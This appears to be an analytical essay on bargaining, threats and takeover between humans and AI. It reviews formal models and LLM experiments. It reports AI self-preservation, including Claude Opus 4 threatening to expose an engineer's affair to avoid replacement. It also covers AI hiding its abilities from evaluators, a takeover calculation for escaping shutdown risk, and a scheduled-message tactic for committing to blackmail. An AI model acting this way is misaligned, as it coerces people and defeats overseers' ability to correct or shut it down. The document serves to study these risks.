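The AI in Thompson's model steals, taxes or buys, but never bargains. Mohseni (2026) models a peaceful bargain between humans and an AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, and asks whether it would leave humans better off than they were before the AI existed. The answer depends on what each side would lose if they stopped cooperating, so the model can also show when an AI could credibly threaten to stop.

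### What humans can keep

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI getting the rest. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its own goal with each unit of resources. It achieves this much only if humans get at least a minimum share, x̄, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Without these, it achieves only a fraction θ as much, so θ measures the AI's independence. The AI can do nothing alone at θ = 0 and does just as well without people at θ = 1.

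Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before the AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so baseline welfare was 0.63. The AI raises s. If s is 5, humans need a share of only 0.2 to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls this break-even share x_h.

Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. It achieves κ(1 − x) by cooperating and κθ by working alone with all the resources, so it gains from cooperation only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans are better off than before only if x is above x_h. If s is 5 and x̄ is at most 0.2, some value of x benefits both sides only if θ is below 0.8.

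Each side may also suffer if bargaining fails. Mohseni writes δ for the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that humans would lose. (In earlier sections δ was a discount factor.) The AI would lose γκ of its output, which leaves it with κ(θ − γ). It will therefore tolerate any human share below 1 − θ + γ, and humans can stay above their baseline only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

In Mohseni's Proposition 1, humans have leverage because the AI needs them (1 − θ) and because they can damage it (γ). If the AI cooperates only to avoid damage, it would be better off without humans, so the relationship no longer benefits both sides.

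Capability does not appear in the condition, because a higher κ raises what the AI achieves with and without humans in the same proportion. It can still matter indirectly. If humans can destroy a fixed 25 units of the AI's output, γ falls from 0.25 when κ is 100 to 0.025 when κ is 1,000. Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it from the model, that more capable AIs will be more independent.

Even when the condition holds, humans may not get the share they need. Under Proposition 2, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power gives humans only what they would have if bargaining failed, or the minimum share x̄ if that is worth more to them. With δ at 0.5, failure would leave humans with 0.32, half their baseline. If x̄ is 0.05, it is worth only 0.22 to them, so the AI can push them down to 0.32, or a share of about 0.08. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A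 share that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but an AI without concern for humans agreed to one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

Proposition 2 applies even to an AI that could achieve nothing alone. Humans would seem to have little reason to give way to such an AI unless they thought it had committed itself to walking out. Mohseni uses bargaining power to represent advantages including commitment, patience and speed, but the model doesn't explain how the AI acquires them.

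### When breaking off pays

Mohseni doesn't work out what a threat would cost the AI, but one can calculate it from his payoffs. Suppose the AI threatens to break off cooperation unless humans accept a smaller share. If they refuse, it can keep the old deal and achieve κ(1 − x), or break off and achieve κ(θ − γ). Its execution cost is the difference:

κ(1 − x) − κ(θ − γ) = κ(1 − x − θ + γ).

Let s be 5, δ be 0.5 and the human share be 0.3, which gives humans a welfare of 0.78.

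| Independence (θ) | Damage humans can do (γ) | AI's execution cost | Human share at which the AI is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2κ | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.2κ | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05κ | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | −0.175κ | 0.125 |

At θ = 0.5 the AI is in the position of the supplier with no other buyer. It would lose by breaking off, so its threat isn't credible without some form of commitment. At θ = 0.9 it would gain by breaking off, so the threat is credible. Humans would then accept a share of 0.1, worth 0.39 to them, which is far below their baseline of 0.63, because a break would leave them with only 0.32. If humans can do 0.25 of damage to the AI, the threat is no longer credible. It becomes credible again if the AI's capability rises tenfold and their power to damage it doesn't.

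Multiplying κ by ten, with θ and γ unchanged, makes the AI's gain or loss ten times larger but doesn't turn a loss into a gain. An extremely capable AI that still needs people would therefore lose a great deal by breaking off with them.

Beyond a certain point, more independence also stops improving the AI's threats. In this example, humans would rather face a break than accept less than about 0.08. Once θ passes 0.92, the AI would gain by breaking off even if humans conceded everything above that minimum, so they would have no reason to concede. Cebul and colleagues worry that powerful states' promises become less credible as their threats become more credible, and this problem applies here in an extreme form. Without commitment, and with γ at 0, the AI can extract a concession only while θ is between 0.7 and 0.92. It wouldn't carry out the threat at lower values, and no concession humans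 would accept could stop it from breaking off at higher ones.

### How badly a break would hurt humans

The model assumes a value for δ and does not derive it from what the AI would choose to do after a break. This assumption can affect whether the AI's threat is credible. With γ at 0, the AI ends up with all the resources, yet humans keep half of their old welfare. If humans were only as productive as before the AI, maintaining that welfare would take 38 per cent of the resources. An AI with θ = 0.9 would achieve 0.56κ with the remaining 62 per cent, compared with 0.7κ under the old deal, so its threat would not be credible.

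Counting the resources that humans keep as part of γ repairs the example. The AI then gains by breaking off only if it can leave humans with less than about 22 per cent. If it could take that remainder without losing anything, it would have no reason to leave them any. Whether the AI's threat is credible therefore depends partly on how well humans could defend what they have.

The AI could also withdraw its help without taking anything. If humans could go straight back to their old way of life, they would fall from 0.78 to 0.63, and no threat of this kind could push them below their baseline. But they may have lost the means to go back.

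*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes one way this could happen. People who rely on an AI to keep track of their commitments, preferences and past decisions may come to feel that they can't manage without it, while the AI doesn't rely on their memories in the same way. Dorri and Zwick apply Emerson's theory and conclude that this dependence gives power to the AI or, more exactly, to the firm behind it. The dependence is greatest when users can't take their records to another provider, since leaving would mean starting again with an assistant that knows nothing about them. The paper offers this as a theory for others to test and reports no experiment.

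Lost habits and records of this kind would raise δ without any attack. If a withdrawal left people 20 per cent worse off than they were before the AI, they would accept a share of 0.14 to avoid it, instead of holding out for 0.2. Dorri and Zwick recommend a right to move one's records elsewhere, which would help in the same way as the town's reservoir.

### Concern for humans

An AI that cares about people has another reason not to carry out its threat. Mohseni's measure of alignment, α, is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare. The rest of the weight, 1 − α, goes to its own goal. At θ = 0.9 and γ = 0, breaking off would gain it 0.2κ towards that goal and cost humans 0.46. It holds back if

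0.46α > 0.2(1 − α)κ.

α has to be above 0.30 when κ is 1, above 0.81 when κ is 10, and above 0.98 when κ is 100. These thresholds depend on the units for welfare and output, but the trend doesn't. A more capable AI gives up more of its goal by sparing people, so it has to care about them more.

Mohseni finds the same pattern for a fully independent AI that humans can't damage. As κ grows, the alignment needed to keep humans above their baseline approaches 1. This result assumes what he calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to humans. The premise may be false. If the AI made human resources more productive as fast as it became more capable, the required alignment would level off below 1.

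Concern for humans may also disappear from a population of AIs. Suppose AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and one kind leaves 20 per cent to humans while a selfish kind leaves nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 30 per cent of what they have, a selfish AI loses 15 per cent on average. That is less than the 20 per cent the other kind gives away, so the selfish kind spreads. Mohseni adds that monitoring gets weaker if the monitors come from the same population, because some of them will be selfish too.

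### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

A dependant can refuse a good offer because it expects the other side to demand more after growing stronger. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell used this problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

Suppose humans and an AI divide 100 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round would settle both rounds and destroy a fifth of the total, leaving 160 for the winner. Humans would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 10 per cent chance in the second. Their expected gain from fighting in the first round is therefore 112. If they wait, the AI need give them only 8 in the second round, because that is all they could then expect from fighting. Even if it gives them the whole 100 in the first round, they end up with 108, so they fight.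 Both sides would do better if the AI promised humans 60 in each round and kept its word. Humans would get 120, and the AI would get 80 instead of the 48 it expects from war. But the AI would want to break the promise in the second round, when it could give humans 8 instead of 60.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein expects shifts in power between humans and AI to be unusually large. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers train them with more data and computing power, and they may begin to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because the weaker side has little time to find allies or adjust the bargain.

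In Mohseni's version (Proposition 5), humans can stop the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the deal they already have. They do so if they expect a worse deal later, even when both sides could have gained by continuing. More alignment doesn't always prevent this waste. In an example with many possible later situations, humans halted wastefully in 65 per cent of them when the AI gave no weight to human welfare (α = 0), and in 86 per cent when α was 0.8. The more aligned AI had given them a better first deal, so they had more to lose by letting the transition continue. The waste disappeared once α rose slightly above 0.995.

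A binding promise would solve the problem, but it would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such arrangements while humans can still halt the transition. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It considers a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI offers them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it become a superintelligence. Once it became one, nobody could punish it for breaking its word. The AI might sincerely mean to keep the promise but be wrong about what it will want later. Even if it could bind itself, humans wouldn't be able to tell.

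The supplement compares bargaining with such an AI to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if at least 80 per cent of the cars on offer work. Dealers who notice this will offer him broken ones. Two programs that can read each other's code may be able to prove that each will cooperate if the other does, and researchers have written simple programs that do this. But humans can't read an advanced AI's mind in that way.

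Threats that depend on commitment are also hard to make credible, because humans can't verify that an AI has committed itself to ending cooperation any better than they can verify its promises. As the AI comes to need humans less, its threats to end cooperation become credible without proof of commitment, but humans still need proof that it will keep its promises.

### Misjudging the AI's strength

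Humans may not know how independent the AI is. If they believe θ is 0.5 when it is 0.9, they will refuse a demand because they think the AI is bluffing, and the AI will break off. An AI whose θ is 0.5 also has reason to claim that it is 0.9.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect serious misjudgements of who would win a conflict between humans and AIs. Scores on the tests developers give AI systems don't translate into odds of winning. The two sides have never fought, the fighting might be mostly digital, and many people may assume an AI could only be docile. Someone who thinks humans are certain to win will see no need to bargain.

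The AI could prove its independence by running for a time without human help, but this might frighten humans into halting it. Mohseni shows that a capable AI may prefer to hide what it can do if humans would halt it once they found out. Suppose the AI values being left to run at 10, and evaluators would catch it hiding its abilities 30 per cent of the time. It hides them if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 7. An AI that cares about humans has the same incentive if it wants to keep running, so hiding its abilities doesn't show that an AI has bad intentions.

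An AI that hides its abilities can't easily use them to make threats. While humans can still halt it, it also can't easily show them that it would manage without them, because they might respond by halting it. It might therefore make no threats until halting it had become too difficult, so its earlier silence would be poor evidence that it was harmless.

### Striking first

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, leaves out bargaining and asks when an AI would simply seize control. The AI earns 1 in each period that it runs. Humans shut it down for good with probability h in any period. It can end this risk by taking over, which costs it C and one period's earnings. If it values 1 in the next period at β now, its earnings are worth

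1/(1 − β(1 − h)) if it stays under human control, and β/(1 − β) − C if it takes over.

Taking over is the better choice if C is less than β/(1 − β) − 1/(1 − β(1 − h)). Saklakov calculates this limit for the first and last rows below, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Value of next period's earnings (β) | Risk of shutdown per period (h) | Most the AI would pay to take over |
|---|---|---|
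| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | less than nothing |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |

A patient AI would give up a lot to escape even a small risk of shutdown. Saklakov concludes that if it would lose nothing by taking over, no stable peace is possible, because humans who understand its position will shut it down before it acts. If it would lose more than it gained by taking over, for example because it cared about people, both sides could safely leave each other alone.

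The argument for this conclusion is informal, and the model assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a takeover could fail and failure led to shutdown, the AI in the first row would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside.

Saklakov also treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, though humans could offer to reduce it. If the AI would lose 20 by taking over, doing so is worthwhile when the risk is 1 per cent but not when it is 0.1 per cent, so a promise of fewer shutdowns could prevent a takeover. But the AI would have to believe the promise, and humans would be weakening their control over an AI that may be growing stronger. Goldstein describes the same problem with off-switches. A side that gives up control of the switch has less power to enforce the rest of the bargain.

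He also thinks fighting would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI may have neither. A threatener that wants to hurt the other side only a little needs limits that both sides can recognise.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could give humans and AIs a reason not to fight each other. By default, they say, humans and AIs with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, no matter what the other side does. An AI in that position could credibly threaten to attack, since it would rather attack anyway. But for the same reason, humans would gain nothing by giving in.

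In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They argue that merely protecting AIs from needless harm would do little to make people safer. Contracts and property would allow a long series of small trades, and they argue that the gains from these would far exceed anything either side could win by fighting. They compare this to the way trade encourages peace between countries.

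The less an AI wants to buy from humans, the less reason it has to trade with them rather than seize what they own. As with taxing and stealing, the choice is between a stream of income and a single haul. With a discount factor of 0.9, trade that earns the AI 10 a year is worth 100, so it would not give that up to seize 60 once. If it learns to make for itself half of what it used to buy, the trade is worth only 50, and it does better to seize the 60.

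Mohseni makes a general version of this objection, arguing that the gains from trade with humans vanish as the AI stops needing them, and that legal rights can't restore those gains. He notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". If an AI owned property, courts could still deter it from breaking the law by threatening to confiscate that property, but somebody has to be strong enough to enforce the judgment. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on that AI's goodwill instead.

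### How long would an AI need people?

An essay on the blog of the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step of making new ones. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

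The AI might learn to do all this itself, with capable robots. But it couldn't be sure of its skills until it had tested them, and humans could notice an AI making chips or running its own power stations much more easily than they could detect its hidden intentions. It could also try to persuade or force the right people to keep working, though there are many of them, spread around the world. The argument assumes that the AI cares about its own future. One reader objected that the essay lists the AI's difficulties without seriously trying to solve them as the AI would, and so misses obvious ways around them.

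Even if the essay is right about the supply chain, its argument rules out only the most extreme threats. An AI that depends on the grid can't credibly threaten to kill the people who run the grid, but it may not need most other people. It might also survive a short break in the supply chain, since the chips it already had could last for years as long as the power stayed on.

Mohseni's Proposition 8 shows that supplying something an AI can't do without gives a group no bargaining power if identical groups compete to supply it. The groups undercut each other until they all get only what they would have without a deal. If one refuses a worse deal, the AI buys from another and loses nothing, so its threat to drop that group is credible even though it couldn't survive without the supply. The groups could prevent this by bargaining as one, but then each would be tempted to make a separate deal,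 as the towns were when they planned their boycott.

A group that controls something nobody else can supply is much safer. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the AI's computing hardware. This group stays above its baseline until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. For everyone else to stay above theirs, α has to reach 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that other people have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. Control of chips might keep an AI from threatening the factories' owners, but everyone else would then depend on how those owners treated them.

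### An AI with no use for people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AIs would have less reason to deceive people if the law let them pursue their own goals openly. According to Mohseni, Barnett also thinks an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. If it wants only a limited amount and satisfying people takes few resources, it gains little by taking what they have. It also has little reason to threaten them, since they have nothing to give it.

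Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans own. Then δ is 0, and humans keep their baseline without any bargain. But he thinks an AI with open-ended goals would also want humans' land, energy and materials. It could get them by outbidding people, without attacking anyone. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, without any hostility toward the animals.

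Barnett's argument is also weaker if people want to be able to correct the AI as well as to live comfortably. An AI with modest goals could easily feed everyone, but it loses something each time humans correct it. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people before it will accept that oversight. Suppose people give equal weight to control and consumption, and the AI would fully achieve its goal if nobody interfered. In Mohseni's model, α must then be at least 0.29 if people with full control would correct the AI 20 per cent of the time, and at least 0.62 if they would correct it 80 per cent of the time.

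## Threats made by and against language models

Early experiments give some evidence of when language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make threats and how they judge the threats they receive. Most of these experiments set models of similar ability against each other, and in the best-known one a model threatens a person whose company is about to replace the model. None involves a far more capable system facing people who depend on it.

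### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intended move. Each then chose its move, which could differ from the one it had announced, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

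Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". On the next turn, opponents de-escalated after 77 of them (27 per cent) and held their position or escalated after the rest. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded. But he doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the threats may have made de-escalation more likely, made it less likely or had no effect.

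Models de-escalated without meeting demands. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The rules gave them some reason not to concede, because the side that escalated more gained territory. Some scenarios also included a warning that backing down would drive away allies.

The models judged a threat's credibility by whether the opponent's earlier words had matched its actions. GPT-5.2 made 241 threats but often failed to back them up, and its opponents learned to discount them. Claude made only 34 and more often escalated after a warning, so its opponents described it as more credible. But opponents de-escalated only slightly more often in response to Claude, after 29 per cent of its threats compared with 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's.

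Payne's design encouraged the models to judge one another in this way. Before each move, Payne gave them a record of what the opponent had announced and done in the last five turns, and asked whether the opponent followed through on its threats. The experiment shows that models can use such a record, but not that they would look for one unprompted.

A record of restraint can also mislead if the threatener's incentives change. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, usually because it held back. With a deadline, it won six of eight. A player that is behind on the last turn will lose if it does nothing, so it has much less to lose by carrying out a threat. In one such game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff. GPT-5.2 then chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out war. A town would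 make the same mistake if it relied on its supplier's ten years of restraint just after the supplier had found another buyer.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings firmly, and that newer models may behave differently.

### A dispute over a meeting time

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied threats in a more ordinary dispute, where two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for their users. The first assistant scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a bad time or no meeting.

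An assistant negotiating a meeting time with another assistant got its preferred time in 2.7 per cent of runs when it negotiated fairly. When the researchers told it to use coercion and gave it tools to penalize the other assistant, it got that time in 53.5 per cent of runs, but 44.7 per cent ended with no meeting. The share with no meeting may be too high, because these runs stopped after 8 turns instead of the usual 12.

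The coercive assistant therefore averaged about 0.54, hardly more than it would have got by always settling for an acceptable time. In most of the breakdowns, the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise while the threatener tended to hold out for more. When the target was instead an overseer that had to approve the other model's work, threats had smaller and less consistent effects.

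Smith and colleagues instructed the models to coerce, so their results don't show how often a model would make a threat without being told to.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to emails (Fortune, 2025). The model could learn from these emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

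Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that its values were different.

A month later, Fortune reported the results of a similar test on models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

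The testers planted a secret about the person in charge of replacing Claude Opus 4, and instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Because the testers created these conditions, the blackmail rates don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use.

These results also depend heavily on the set-up. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a simpler version in which the model only had to answer one email. Between 0 and 41.5 per cent of the replies were coercive, depending on the model. Framing the relationship as one of trust reduced the highest rate from 41.5 to 19 per cent.

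Anthropic later changed how it trains its models. According to The Next Web (2026), the company says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. A zero on this test may not mean that a model behaves better in general. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader assessment. Training on stories about AIs behaving well, which were very unlike the tests, did improve its behaviour more generally.

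Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four kinds of misconduct other than blackmail in recent models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. Evidently, removing one kind of misbehaviour doesn't remove them all.

### Should the engineer believe the threat?

Suppose the engineer refuses and the replacement is about to go ahead. The model could expose him with one email. It has no future benefits to lose, and the company can hardly punish it more than it already plans to, so its only substantial reason to hold back is any concern it has for the engineer. Even a little concern would make keeping quiet the better choice. A model with none would be indifferent, unless exposing him would gain it something, perhaps by removing him from the decision and delaying the replacement.

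If the threat succeeds, the model stays in operation longer. But it can succeed only if the engineer has the authority to stop the replacement and can do so without his colleagues discovering why.

The model will also still know about the affair after the engineer complies. Like a blackmailer who receives regular payments, it has a reason to keep quiet, because the engineer would have no reason to keep it running once it exposed him. But it could still use the secret to make further demands, so its assurance is weak.

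Unlike most blackmail victims, the engineer can disconnect the blackmailer. Suppose that if he refuses, he has a 90 per cent chance of cutting off the model's email in time, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of exposure. If he complies, the model keeps running with the secret, and he might put the chance that the secret eventually comes out at 20 per cent. He should then refuse, even if keeping the model had no other downside for him.

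A model that is blackmailing an engineer could make it more dangerous for him to refuse by scheduling a message that goes out unless the model cancels it. This would commit the model to its threat, provided that the engineer knew about the message and couldn't find and delete it. He would also be in a much worse position if he couldn't disconnect the model. The published blackmail rates count how often models made threats, so they don't show whether a real engineer would have given in.

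### Surrogate goals

People may also use AI agents to bargain for them, and other parties may threaten those agents. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent care about some harmless outcome as much as a harmful one. A threatener can then threaten the harmless outcome instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out that threat, the agent's owner is not harmed.

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. If the business's agent would mind just as much if the threatener burned the $100, the threatener can threaten to do that instead.

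The town could use the same device against the supplier with no other buyer. Suppose an AI agent negotiates for the town, and the supplier has bound itself to carry out its threats. The supplier would lose 10 by stopping supply, so the town makes its agent care as much about the supplier burning 10 of its own money as about a stop in supply. If the agent refuses to pay more, the supplier burns the money and keeps delivering at the old price.

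| | Supplier threatens to stop | Supplier threatens to burn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays the extra 20 | Supplier 30, town 50 | Supplier 30, town 50 |
| Agent refuses, supplier acts | Supplier 0, town 25 | Supplier 0, town 70 |

If the agent pays 60 per cent of the time in both cases, the supplier expects 18 from either threat. The town expects 40 when the supplier threatens to stop and 58 when it threatens to burn money. Unlike a policy of never giving in, the surrogate goal doesn't make threats less profitable, so the supplier has no reason to resist it. The town pays the extra 20 as often as before.

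The supplier has no reason to prefer the harmless threat either. The town could give it a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to the threat of a real cut-off. If the agent paid only 55 per cent of the time when threatened with a cut-off, the supplier would expect 16.5 from that threat and 18 from threatening to burn money. But a supplier that ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps because it didn't understand it, would then face more refusals and cut off the town more often.

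A surrogate goal also doesn't protect against a supplier that gains by cutting off the water. If another buyer will pay 35, the supplier would rather sell the water to that buyer than burn money.

### Putting a surrogate goal into a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers selected and corrected. In one, a dishonest company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an entry in a directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it normally gave in to the first.

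They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer both kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. Each step used a separate conversation, so the model that responded didn't know that the original threat was harmless.
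- The last method used the same three steps but fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

The researchers also checked whether the methods had the unwanted side effect of making models protect money from fire when nobody was making a threat. They used 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone threatening to burn it. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability, while the other methods had little or no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prefer the three-step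 procedure.

These results come from old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published the paper. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied and sensible answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can respond to two threats in the same way, but it doesn't show that those responses are wise.

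### Why the threatener must believe in the goal

A surrogate goal protects the town only if the supplier believes the agent has it. If the supplier thinks the agent will ignore burnt money, it expects 0 from threatening to burn 10 and 18 from threatening to stop. It will then threaten to stop, and the town will be no safer than before.

The supplier has good reason to doubt that the town's surrogate goal is real. Once the supplier has switched to the harmless threat, the town would do better if its agent always refused, because the town would then keep 70 every time instead of 58 on average. The town is therefore tempted to announce a surrogate goal and secretly give its agent different instructions. To be believed, the town has to show that the goal is real and that it can't secretly remove the goal later.

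Oesterheld and colleagues state this condition, but their experiments test only how the agent responds, not whether a threatener would trust it. Letting the supplier test the agent with mock threats might help, but the supplier would still need proof that the town would use the same agent with the same instructions in the real negotiation.
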